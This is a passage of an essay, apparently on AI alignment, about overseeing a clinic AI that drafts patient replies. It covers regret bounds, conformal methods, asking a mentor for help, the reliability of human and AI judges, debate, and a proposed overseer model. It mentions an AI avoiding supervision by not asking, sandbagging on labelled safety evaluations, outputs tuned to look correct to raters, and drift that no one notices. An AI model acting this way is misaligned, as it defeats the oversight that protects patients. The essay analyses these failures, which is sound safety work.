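Online learning theory covers this kind of problem. Suppose the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped and has no false bottoms where training could get stuck. If the AI takes a small downhill step after every case, its total loss exceeds that of any fixed set of settings by at most

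$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting settings to the ones we compare with, $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the steepest slope, which grows with $\rho$. Tiny steps make the first term large because the AI learns too slowly, and big steps make the second large because it overreacts to each case. The best step size is $D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which brings the total down to $DG\sqrt{T}$. The cases can come in any order, even one that an opponent picks, so the clinic doesn't need exchangeability.

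For convex losses, delay matters less than Christiano's bound suggests. The clinic could run $k$ copies of the AI in rotation, so that each copy gets its verdict before its next case. Each copy handles $T/k$ cases and loses about $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so together they lose about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. With a delay of 100 and a million decisions, the average gap is $0.01\rho$ instead of $0.1\rho$.

The bound assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it isn't proven for them. Christiano expected something similar to hold, because an aligned AI would have to come out of the same imperfect training, and the fair comparison is with the best AI that such training can find. Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment is consistent with this, since regrading the model's current stories recovered the whole gain, most of which a fixed grader had lost.

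The proof's other assumption, a good objective, is harder to meet because it means a score that reflects everything a decision leads to. A clinician with three minutes can't know whether a reply will prevent a stroke in five years. Christiano accepted the weaker aim of doing as well in expectation as an aligned AI, given what anyone could know at the time.

The clinic doesn't have to judge every case. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that if a learner shown every answer has regret of at most $R(T)$, one shown a random $m$ of the $T$ answers, on average, has regret of at most $\frac{T}{m}R(m)$. Judging a tenth of the drafts would take clinicians 50 hours a month instead of 500, and when $R$ grows as $\sqrt{T}$, it would raise the bound on regret by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

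They can't stop judging cases and retraining the AI, however, because the bound covers only the cases the AI goes on learning from. An AI that has done much better than its bound for years could still get the next thousand messages wrong, if they are of a new kind, without exceeding the bound.

### A threshold that moves after each error

Retraining a large model after every few cases may be impractical, but adjusting one number is easy. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this with the error rate that a conformal method aims for. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate the clinic wants and $\alpha_t$ the rate the method uses to build the set for case $t$. If the set misses the right answer, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

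$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a 10% target and the step size they used, $\gamma = 0.005$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.45 percentage points, so the next set tends to be larger. A correct set raises it by 0.05 points. Nine correct sets cancel one error, so $\alpha_t$ holds steady only if one set in ten is wrong.

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't be wrong. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and can't be right. So $\alpha_t$ always turns back before it goes more than $\gamma$ past either end, and since errors and successes are all that move it, the error rate can't stray far from the target for long. If $\bar{e}_T$ is the share of the first $T$ sets that are wrong, then

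$$|\bar{e}_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\; 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

With a starting value of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 drafts and 1.8 points after 10,000. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds through both the flu and the drug recall.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how much stock prices would swing from day to day. With a fixed $\alpha_t$, the intervals for Fannie Mae missed too often during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, with the counties reporting from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time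 zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A useless method that lists all three of the clinic's verdicts for nine of every ten drafts and none for the tenth would also be wrong exactly 10% of the time.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose the recall makes every set wrong until the sets contain all three verdicts. There can then be 23 errors in a row if $\alpha_t$ starts at 10%, and 112 if an easy summer has raised it to 50%. A larger $\gamma$ shortens these runs but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the error rate in an idealised model of slow drift. Even when 0.005 is the best step size for that drift, the bound allows the error rate at a given moment to be typically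 7 percentage points off target.

All of this assumes that someone learns the right answer to each case before the next one arrives. With stock prices, the answer arrives without extra work, but the clinic would have to check every draft, which would again take 500 hours a month. Gibbs and Candès left open how to handle answers that arrive late or in batches. The clinic could check and update on only a random tenth of its drafts, since their expected error rate matches that of the rest, but it would then take ten months instead of one to get within 1.8 points. Unlike selective release in batches, the method also doesn't limit the share of bad replies among those the AI sends on its own.

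### When an error can't be undone

Retraining can't help a patient who has already died after a bad reply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore drop the assumption that every mistake is recoverable. In their model, the AI sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor (the overseer, in the clinic), who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of getting through all $T$ cases without a catastrophe.

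Total regret has to go to zero, not just average regret as in ordinary online learning, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 on each draft makes a catastrophe likely within a month. The share of cases on which the AI asks for help should also shrink towards zero as $T$ grows.

In general, no method can do both. Suppose a million messages fall evenly into 10,000 kinds, and learning the right action for one kind reveals nothing about the others. The AI asks about 1,000 kinds and guesses on the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 of the remaining 900,000 messages. Even if each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof builds cases of this type for every $T$ and shows that the AI's chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as $T$ grows.

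Plaut and colleagues escape this result with two assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. For some classes, the cases must also not be too concentrated on a few inputs. The other is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in case $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is what the mentor would do, then

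$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. The clinic can't assume this if it measures similarity by wording, since messages about 5 mg and 50 mg would again look almost the same. A suitable measure would have to place them far apart.

The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answer, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also queries the mentor before taking any action that the mentor hasn't approved in a similar case, which keeps the risk from each mistake small. The total risk, which is the number of mistakes multiplied by the risk from each, therefore goes to zero.

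If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a case, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of cases on which the AI asks as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives up a little of the first rate to improve the second, so that both shrink as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the consequences for a million cases are these:

| Numbers describing a case | Share asked, 2024 method | Share asked, 2025 method | Growth in cases needed to halve the 2025 share |
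|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 4 million times |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | $2^{202}$ times |

Language models usually represent a message with thousands of numbers. Real messages may vary in far fewer ways, but if they varied in around 100 ways, the clinic would ask a clinician about nearly every draft.

The 2025 paper also answers a question the earlier one left open, which is whether the AI can do its job well when its actions change what happens next. For example, a reply that stops a medicine may put the patient in hospital, which changes the patient's later messages. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back from either. An AI that can only learn by trying has to guess, but one with a mentor can ask. The paper proves that any method with vanishing total regret in the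 catastrophe problem also does nearly as well as the mentor when actions have lasting effects. Over $T$ steps, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $T+1$ times its regret in the catastrophe problem, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. The comparison is with the mentor's own results from the same starting point, so if the AI enters hell early, the reward it loses by doing so counts toward the shortfall. If the mentor makes mistakes, the guarantee is only that the AI will do nearly as well as that mentor.

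Sometimes there is no mentor to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the AI decline to act instead, for a reward of zero. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the AI learns the result only if it acts. They assume that acting is beneficial on perfectly familiar cases and that the reward changes gradually as cases become less familiar. Their algorithm experiments only within a certain distance of the familiar cases and stops acting in any region where the results show harm. The algorithm's average regret goes to zero if the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

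If every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can achieve this. A single trial could be ruinous, and never trying could mean giving up a reward every time. The clinic also can't treat not answering as a safe default when a patient has chest pain.

### Whether an AI can tell that a case is unfamiliar

The guarantees about asking for help require the AI to measure perfectly how similar a new case is to old ones. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test that suggests AI systems fall far short of this in practice. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and continued to the right-hand wall.

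The agent could then hand over to an expert for the rest of a level. Several established ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of the level, whether to hand over. Two very simple rules worked best: handing over when no action had a high probability, and handing over with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. It helps only because heading for the wall does no harm in CoinRun, whereas a patient given the wrong dose could be harmed before a similar clue appeared.

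Language models may be better at noticing risk. Plaut also reports an experiment in which 12 of them carried out 144 simulated tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. Telling them exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not compare this with a prompt that simply urged caution, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement in safety.

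An AI that wanted to avoid supervision could also not ask. Plaut accepts this and intends the method to help train an AI to be cautious, not to catch one that is already misaligned. Random audits don't depend on the AI's willingness to ask, so the clinic would want them too.

### Small changes that add up

Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. No single decision could do much damage, and people would have time to retrain the AI after each one. He didn't think these low stakes would make AI safe, because things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't understand what the pieces were doing.

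Suppose the clinic's AI tells 1,000 patients a month to come in, and that retraining makes it 1% less likely to do so each month, perhaps because patients rate reassuring replies more highly. In the first month, it tells ten fewer patients to come in, well within the ordinary variation of about 30. After five years, it tells about 550 patients a month to come in. A clinician could have approved every reply as a reasonable judgment call.

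The regret bound doesn't help here because it measures losses by the overseer's score. If each decision does a little harm that the score misses, the total harm grows in proportion to $T$, not $\sqrt{T}$, and more retraining doesn't reduce it. Retraining may even increase the harm, because clinicians who read the AI's drafts every day could gradually adopt its standard for when a patient needs to be seen, and their verdicts would then train the next version.

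The clinic could catch this particular drift by keeping its old drafts and comparing referral rates over years instead of months. It could also ask doctors who never use the AI to judge a sample. Both checks depend on someone knowing what to look for. If the AI also adjusts appointment rules, drug orders and agreements with other hospitals, each change may come with a sensible reason while nobody can work out the combined effect of the changes on patients. The clinic could then judge every decision on time, retrain the AI on all of them, and still not know that its patients were getting worse care.

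## What judgments cost and how far they can be trusted

Every way of overseeing the clinic's AI uses clinicians' time and treats their verdicts as correct. At three minutes a verdict, reading all 10,000 drafts takes 500 hours a month, and reading a random 300 takes 15. If the AI escalates a tenth of its drafts, reading those takes 50 hours, and judging 500 drafts a month to reset the release threshold takes another 25. For a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, clinicians would spend 300 hours at the start, at six minutes a comparison, and the clinic would still need a monthly sample to check how well the model was working.

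| Approach | Hours in the first month | Hours in the first year | What the clinic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every draft | 500 | 6,000 | A verdict on each draft |
| Random sample of 300 a month | 15 | 180 | An estimate of the average error rate |
| Escalating a tenth, with monthly calibration | 75 | 900 | A limit on the expected share of bad drafts among those released |
| Reward model trained once, with monthly samples | 315 | 480 | A score for any draft and an estimate of the average error rate |
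| Reward model retrained from scratch every three months, with monthly samples | 315 | 1,380 | The same, with more current scores |

Over a year, the reward model takes about half as much time as selective release if the messages stay much the same, and about one and a half times as much if they keep changing. Escalating only a tenth of messages is optimistic, since the weaker models in Dong and Shinnou's tests escalated far more than that at strict targets.

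Published timings are somewhat longer than three minutes. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, paid six physicians $25 an hour to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions. Rating a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds (about $1.66), and rating it sentence by sentence took 460 seconds ($3.19). At those speeds, the clinic would need 665 or 1,277 hours to judge a month's drafts. Correcting a draft can take longer still. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, reports that physicians may spend more time editing an AI's reply than they would have spent writing one.

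Some of this reading may be unnecessary. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never got a response. If the clinic's messages were similar, filtering out those that wouldn't get a response would leave 2,000 drafts to judge, which would take 100 hours.

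Judging drafts can also make patients wait. A clinician who reads a random sample after the replies have gone out delays nobody, but finds a bad reply only after the patient has it. An escalated draft has to wait for a clinician. After an update to the AI, every draft has to wait until the clinic has a new threshold. About 500 drafts arrive in a day and a half, so the clinicians could read them all and use the verdicts for calibration. But Monday's messages may differ from Saturday's, and reading a full week's drafts would take 117 hours.

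### How the judge's errors get through

The error rates that conformal methods and random checks guarantee are rates of disagreement with the recorded verdict. If a clinician approves a bad reply, it enters the calibration set as a good one, and the error rate is calculated on that basis.

Suppose clinicians wrongly approve 5% of the month's drafts, perhaps because the mistake shows only in a part of the chart that nobody opens. They correctly reject another 10% and never reject a good draft. The records show 9,000 acceptable drafts, but 500 of them are actually bad. The clinic uses selective release with a 2% target, and the AI sends 8,000 drafts on its own. About 160 of these are bad according to the records. If the predictor can't tell the 500 wrongly approved drafts from the good ones, about 436 more of the released drafts are bad, and the true error rate is 7.4%.

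It could be higher, because drafts that fooled the clinicians may also get high scores from a predictor trained on their verdicts. Let $\alpha$ be the recorded error rate among released drafts, $\beta$ the share of all drafts that the judges wrongly approve, and $s$ the share released. Then

$$\text{true error rate among released drafts} \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{s}.$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 8.25%. If the clinic released only the 1,000 highest-scoring drafts to be careful, the limit would rise to 52%, because all 500 wrongly approved drafts could be among them. Judging more calibration drafts makes the estimate of $\alpha$ more precise but does not change $\beta$.

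A second opinion helps only if the second clinician makes different mistakes. In the example, the clinicians miss 500 of 1,500 bad drafts, or one in three. If a second clinician missed one in three independently, about 167 bad drafts would get past both. But if both miss the same drafts because neither opens the chart, all 500 still get through.

A reward model learns from the same mistaken verdicts, and using it to train an AI can make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes an AI's work towards looking correct to people, so the errors that remain are like the ones people miss. The clinic's 5% could therefore grow during training while the recorded error rate falls.

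### How well people judge

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where the clinic would most want reliable ratings.

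Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. The average of their ratings might match nobody's view of good care, and asking more psychiatrists wouldn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Three raters are also too few to show how common each view is.

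Experts agree more on some questions than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for how soothing a reply was but 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user. Panels can help when the differences between experts are mostly noise. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) found that a single expert's ratings of simulated counselling sessions had a reliability of only 0.03 to 0.26, but averaging over many experts raised it to about 0.8 on four of the five measures. A panel of eight would need 120 hours to judge 300 of the clinic's drafts.

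People also become worse at finding errors when an AI explains why an answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could see the full article, three relevant passages, or an explanation from another AI, which the researchers had told to justify the answer.

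| Help given | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (implied by the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | About 40% |

This test is close to one that could have settled the two alignment researchers' disagreement about relying on a model's reasons. The people who saw AI explanations were the fastest and no less confident, but they missed more than half of the errors. Clinicians might be harder to persuade, and explanations written to be accurate might mislead people less. Still, showing a clinician the relevant lines of the chart seems safer than showing the AI's argument for its draft.

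Long outputs are hard even for specialists to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, mostly sentences into which the researchers had put an error. The experts judged only 60.8% of these correctly, even though they knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

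People who notice an error don't always act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments, but they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the share of automatically transcribed notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to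 think of something that isn't on the page. A clinician could easily approve a reply about the missed blood-pressure tablet without noticing that it never explains when to call the clinic.

The clinic can measure its own judges by planting drafts with known errors. If clinicians reject a share $c$ of the planted bad drafts, a share $f$ of known good ones, and a share $q$ of ordinary drafts, the true share of bad drafts is

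$$p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

With the rates from *EduPanel*, $c = 0.44$ and $f = 0.10$, a 12% rejection rate for ordinary drafts would imply that 5.9% of them are bad. Lowering $f$ only slightly, to 0.08, nearly doubles that estimate to 11.1%. The correction also assumes that clinicians catch planted errors as often as they catch the AI's own errors.

### Whether AI judges do better

An AI judge could read all 10,000 drafts in the time a clinician takes to read a few. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with physicians about the correctness and relevance of medical answers roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. In *What Users Cannot See*, agreement between two AI judges and the average of two experts' scores was between 0.63 and 0.72. An average is easier to agree with than a single expert because it smooths out individual quirks, so these figures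 don't show that the AI judges were better than the experts.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two studies. In one, which used real medical cases, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In the other, the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped little. The paper recommends testing an AI judge against physicians separately on each criterion. The clinic might find that it can rely on an AI judge for tone but not for dose changes, or the reverse.

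AI judges have their own biases. In the counselling study, they often rewarded a respectful tone, a clear structure and quick planning in sessions that experts found emotionally shallow. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to sharing the experts' concerns. Other AIs' opinions can also sway AI judges. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models revised their answers after seeing those of their peers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a score for endorsing a particular wrong answer rose from 0.14 with no peers to 0.33 when every peer was wrong. A jury whose members read one another's verdicts may therefore give the clinic much less than several independent opinions.

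Jung and colleagues escalate a case when an AI judge isn't confident. This limits how often the judge disagrees with people, but it doesn't protect against errors that people make too.

### Learning from someone with mistaken beliefs

A mistaken verdict can still be evidence of what the judge wants. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and people watching the video rated it well because they thought it had succeeded. Someone who knows what these people believed can conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and needn't conclude that they wanted it to stop in front of the ball.

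The theory describes behaviour by a list of features. Let $\lambda_k$ be how strongly feature $k$ is really present, $\epsilon_k$ how strongly the judge believes it is present, and $R_k$ how much the judge values it. Then

$$\text{judge's score} = \sum_k \epsilon_k R_k, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k.$$

If the learner knows the features and the judge's beliefs, it can try to work out the values $R_k$ from the scores. Suppose a clinician scores three drafts:

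| Draft | Actual content | What the clinician believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clear answer | Clear answer | 3 |
| B | Clear answer, wrong dose | Clear answer | 3 |
| C | Clear answer, wrong dose | Clear answer, wrong dose | −7 |

An ordinary reward model trained only on A and B would assign no penalty to a wrong dose. A learner that accounts for the clinician missing the wrong dose in B could infer from the same drafts only that a clear answer is worth 3. The value of a wrong dose would remain unknown and could even be positive. Draft C shows that this value is −10, so the learner can correct B's score to −7, even though the clinician never noticed B's mistake.

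Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The scores determine the true values if every possible behaviour's real features are a weighted sum of the features the judge believes are present in the observed cases. In practice, the judge must notice each kind of fault at least sometimes. If no clinician ever recognises a certain drug interaction, the learner cannot discover from any number of verdicts that they would object to it, unless it has other information about their values.

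Few people could write down what a clinician believes about each draft, so Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI's internal activity as the list of features. The AI's features when prompted to think like a typical human evaluator would stand in for the clinician's beliefs. A learner would fit the clinician's scores to those features, then apply the fitted values to the features the AI represents without the prompt. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, and they call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part, because an AI told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing what it represents internally.

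The approach also wouldn't resolve disagreements among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, who could read the same reply correctly and still want different things. The clinic would need to learn a separate set of values for each psychiatrist or decide whose to use.

### Debate and smaller questions

The clinic can help its judges reach fewer mistaken verdicts, instead of correcting them afterwards. In *debate*, one AI argues that a draft is fit to send, another argues that it isn't, and a clinician decides. Having an opponent try to expose a false argument is meant to make it easier to reject. Lang and Forré cite two 2024 studies as evidence that people get better at identifying the truth when the debaters are optimised to be persuasive.

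Hearing both sides seems better than hearing one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers that were right half the time. They wrongly trusted answers most often when the explanation argued only for the answer, and least often when it gave both the answer's merits and its faults. Huang and colleagues' experts also improved when, instead of judging claims from scratch, they decided between the current verdict and an AI's evidence against it. Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds with increasingly capable AIs. But an expert who reviews only disputed claims won't catch a wrong verdict that the AI agrees with.

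Debate also depends on recognising misleading arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and AIs argued for assigned answers, some of them false. Raters who later labelled the arguments agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Only 1.4% of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no outright false ones, so a persuader who misled people had usually also said something that a fact-check could expose. Debaters trained to win might learn to avoid such falsehoods.

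*Decomposition* splits a hard judgment into easier ones. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate single sentences instead of whole answers, agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to 0.90, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks stayed low either way, since no single sentence can show that a warning is missing. Rating three sentences per answer gave similar results to rating six and took about as long as rating the whole answer.

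Asking raters smaller questions may also reduce a bias towards long answers. When raters judged whole answers for correctness, physicians' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for two AI models. When raters judged each sentence separately, the physicians scored 0.99 and the models 0.98 and 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters had mistaken length for quality. If so, training the clinic's AI with a reward model based on whole-answer ratings would make its replies longer. The clinic could have someone check each sentence for correctness, judge the relevance of the whole draft, and use a checklist to find missing warnings.

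### Training an overseer

People can't think of every question worth asking about an AI. *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research lab Transluce, proposes training another AI, the overseer, to help. Transluce would write about 100,000 small programs that each run an experiment on the AI under study. It would run each program on about 10,000 inputs and train the overseer to predict the results. The training data would be correct in one sense, because each result comes from running the program.

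One example program tests for *sandbagging*, when an AI deliberately does worse on a test. The program gives the AI a set of tasks with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and another AI rates the skill of the answers from 0 to 10. The overseer has to predict which kinds of task produce a gap of more than 1.5 points between the two versions. A user could ask about sandbagging in ordinary language and get back a program, the suspicious tasks, and reproducible results. At the clinic, a similar program might look for messages that the AI answers more reassuringly when the patient mentions a long wait for an appointment.

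Transluce has published a plan but no results. Transluce would first test whether the overseer learns individual tasks, then whether training on about 100 tasks improves its performance on each of them, and then whether it can handle a new task without further training.

Checking a failure that the overseer reports is much easier than knowing whether it has found every failure. Running the program can confirm that the AI behaves badly on certain messages, provided the AI rating the replies is right, but it can't rule out that the overseer missed something worse. For that, the clinic would again be relying on a learned function to generalise, this time from one set of experiments to whatever matters in use.

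A reported failure may also be too rare to matter. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) of Transluce described an investigating AI that learned to find situations in which a model encourages self-harm. She noted that such searches don't measure how likely those situations are in the real world. To estimate that, developers need data from real users or realistic simulations of them.

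The clinic has live cases, so it can recover part of what it loses by trusting the overseer. Suppose the overseer reads a month's 10,000 drafts and flags 300, all of them bad. Clinicians then read a random 300 of the 9,700 it passed and find six bad ones. The overseer has probably missed about 194 bad drafts, which brings the month's total to about 494. Reading the sample takes 15 hours, and the range is still fairly wide, as between 0.7% and 4.3% of the passed drafts could be bad. The clinic can also treat the overseer as another source of scores and use clinicians' verdicts to set the release threshold, which keeps the conformal guarantee even if the overseer is poor.

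These checks can't find mistakes that both the overseer and the clinicians miss. The clinic could plant errors to measure how often both miss the kinds of faults it already knows about, and it might find other missed mistakes by following up some patients months later. If the clinic uses the overseer for judgments that no clinician can make, such as whether a year of small changes to appointment rules has harmed patients, it can't check those judgments by reading more drafts.

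## Whether case judgments can do without a general theory of values

A clinician can often tell that a reply is fit to send without being able to state a rule that makes it so. Suppose the AI drafts a reply to the man with advanced cancer who wants to stop chemotherapy in time to enjoy his daughter's wedding. It tells him that the decision is his, explains what he may lose by stopping, and offers him a call with his oncologist. The clinician approves the draft but couldn't give a general principle for weighing a good month against a longer life. If verdicts like this need a theory of values to justify them, judging cases only postpones finding one.

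In 2005 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that someone can be justified in accepting a particular moral judgment without first accepting an exceptionless general principle, even a tacit one that nobody could put into words. His argument starts from statistics, where inferring the answer to a case directly from other cases can work better than inferring a rule and then applying it, as Vapnik's principle suggests. It can be reasonable to use a method that works better, and judging a moral case in the light of other cases can be an inference of the same direct kind. So the clinician can reasonably approve the draft without holding any exceptionless principle about honesty or length of life. Harman left open whether people actually reason this way, which is a hard empirical question.

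### Whether accurate predictions make justified verdicts

Harman only needs to claim that direct inference *can* do better, and it did on Vapnik's molecules. But the method gained that advantage by using all the test molecules together, and a clinician answering one man has no batch of test cases to use.

In *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*, Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debated whether simply going from case to case is enough. The philosopher Paul Thagard thought this part of the idea was old, and pointed to research on analogy and on concepts that people store as remembered examples. Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni answered that matching new cases to similar old ones still defines a rule, for the same reason that labelling drafts one at a time does. By that standard, a clinician who compares the man with remembered patients is also following a rule, and the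 statistical results give no reason to prefer the comparison.

But the clinician can follow a rule in this thin sense without accepting it as a principle, and might reject many of its answers on sight. Harman's conclusion can still hold even if its statistical support is weaker than it looks.

Thagard also quotes a simpler argument from Bertrand Russell. If a principle implies a verdict, the verdict is at least as probable as the principle, since it can be right when the principle is wrong:

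$$P(\text{verdict}) \ge P(\text{principle})$$

A clinician may be 99% sure that the patient who forgot a blood-pressure tablet shouldn't take two tonight, but only 80% sure that no patient should ever double up after missing a dose. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, makes the similar logical point that someone can accept that a promise counts in favour of an act in one case without accepting that promises always do. But people's best way of knowing the verdict on a case may still be to apply a general principle. For example, parents teach children that lying is bad in general, rather than that a particular lie was bad.

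Showing that a method's judgments are justified is harder than showing that they are accurate, because learning theory counts an answer as an error when it differs from the label. When the statistician Glenn Shafer asked what the theory could offer a juror, Harman and Kulkarni replied that they would first need to know which past verdicts were correct, and suggested that experienced judges might tell them. Labels for moral cases would also come from people, so a method with a low error rate would be good at predicting what those people decide. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, so a method that predicted those doctors' verdicts perfectly would have approved replies that hid the diagnosis. By the late 1970s, nearly all American doctors preferred to tell patients.

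Even with correct labels, a predictor can be accurate for the wrong reasons. In their review of Harman and Kulkarni's *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) point out that when data are scarce, a rule known to be too simple often predicts better than one of the right form. They add that good predictions can fail once someone acts on them. For example, nicotine-stained clothes predict lung cancer, but a government programme to launder them wouldn't prevent it. At the clinic, an invitation to call back may predict approval because careful drafts usually contain one, but adding it to a careless draft doesn't make the draft safe.

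A principle would be no better justified than a verdict if its only support came from the same doctors. Philosophers often defend principles by *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they fit, but Harman and Kulkarni consider the results fragile and unreliable. So a verdict may be no worse justified without a principle than with one. Harman wanted to show roughly this, but it leaves open how well justified either verdict is.

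Anyone who judges case by case still has to decide which cases are alike. Shafer notes that opposing lawyers will place the same case in quite different series of earlier cases. One clinician might compare the man's request to those of patients who abandoned treatment and regretted it, and another to those of patients who refused a ventilator. Choosing between them means deciding whether the message is about keeping to a treatment or about who controls the end of a life. That is a value judgment, and Shafer doubts that machine learning can contribute anything to it. But the clinician needs to do much less to make it than to rank every possible outcome.

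### Whether people can trust a judge who has no principles

Some philosophers go much further than Harman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses *generalists* for those who think morality is best understood through principles and *particularists* for those who deny it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a consideration that favours an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Similarly, in the clinic, the fact that a reply reassures the patient seems to count in its favour when the patient has a mild rash and against it when the patient has chest pain.

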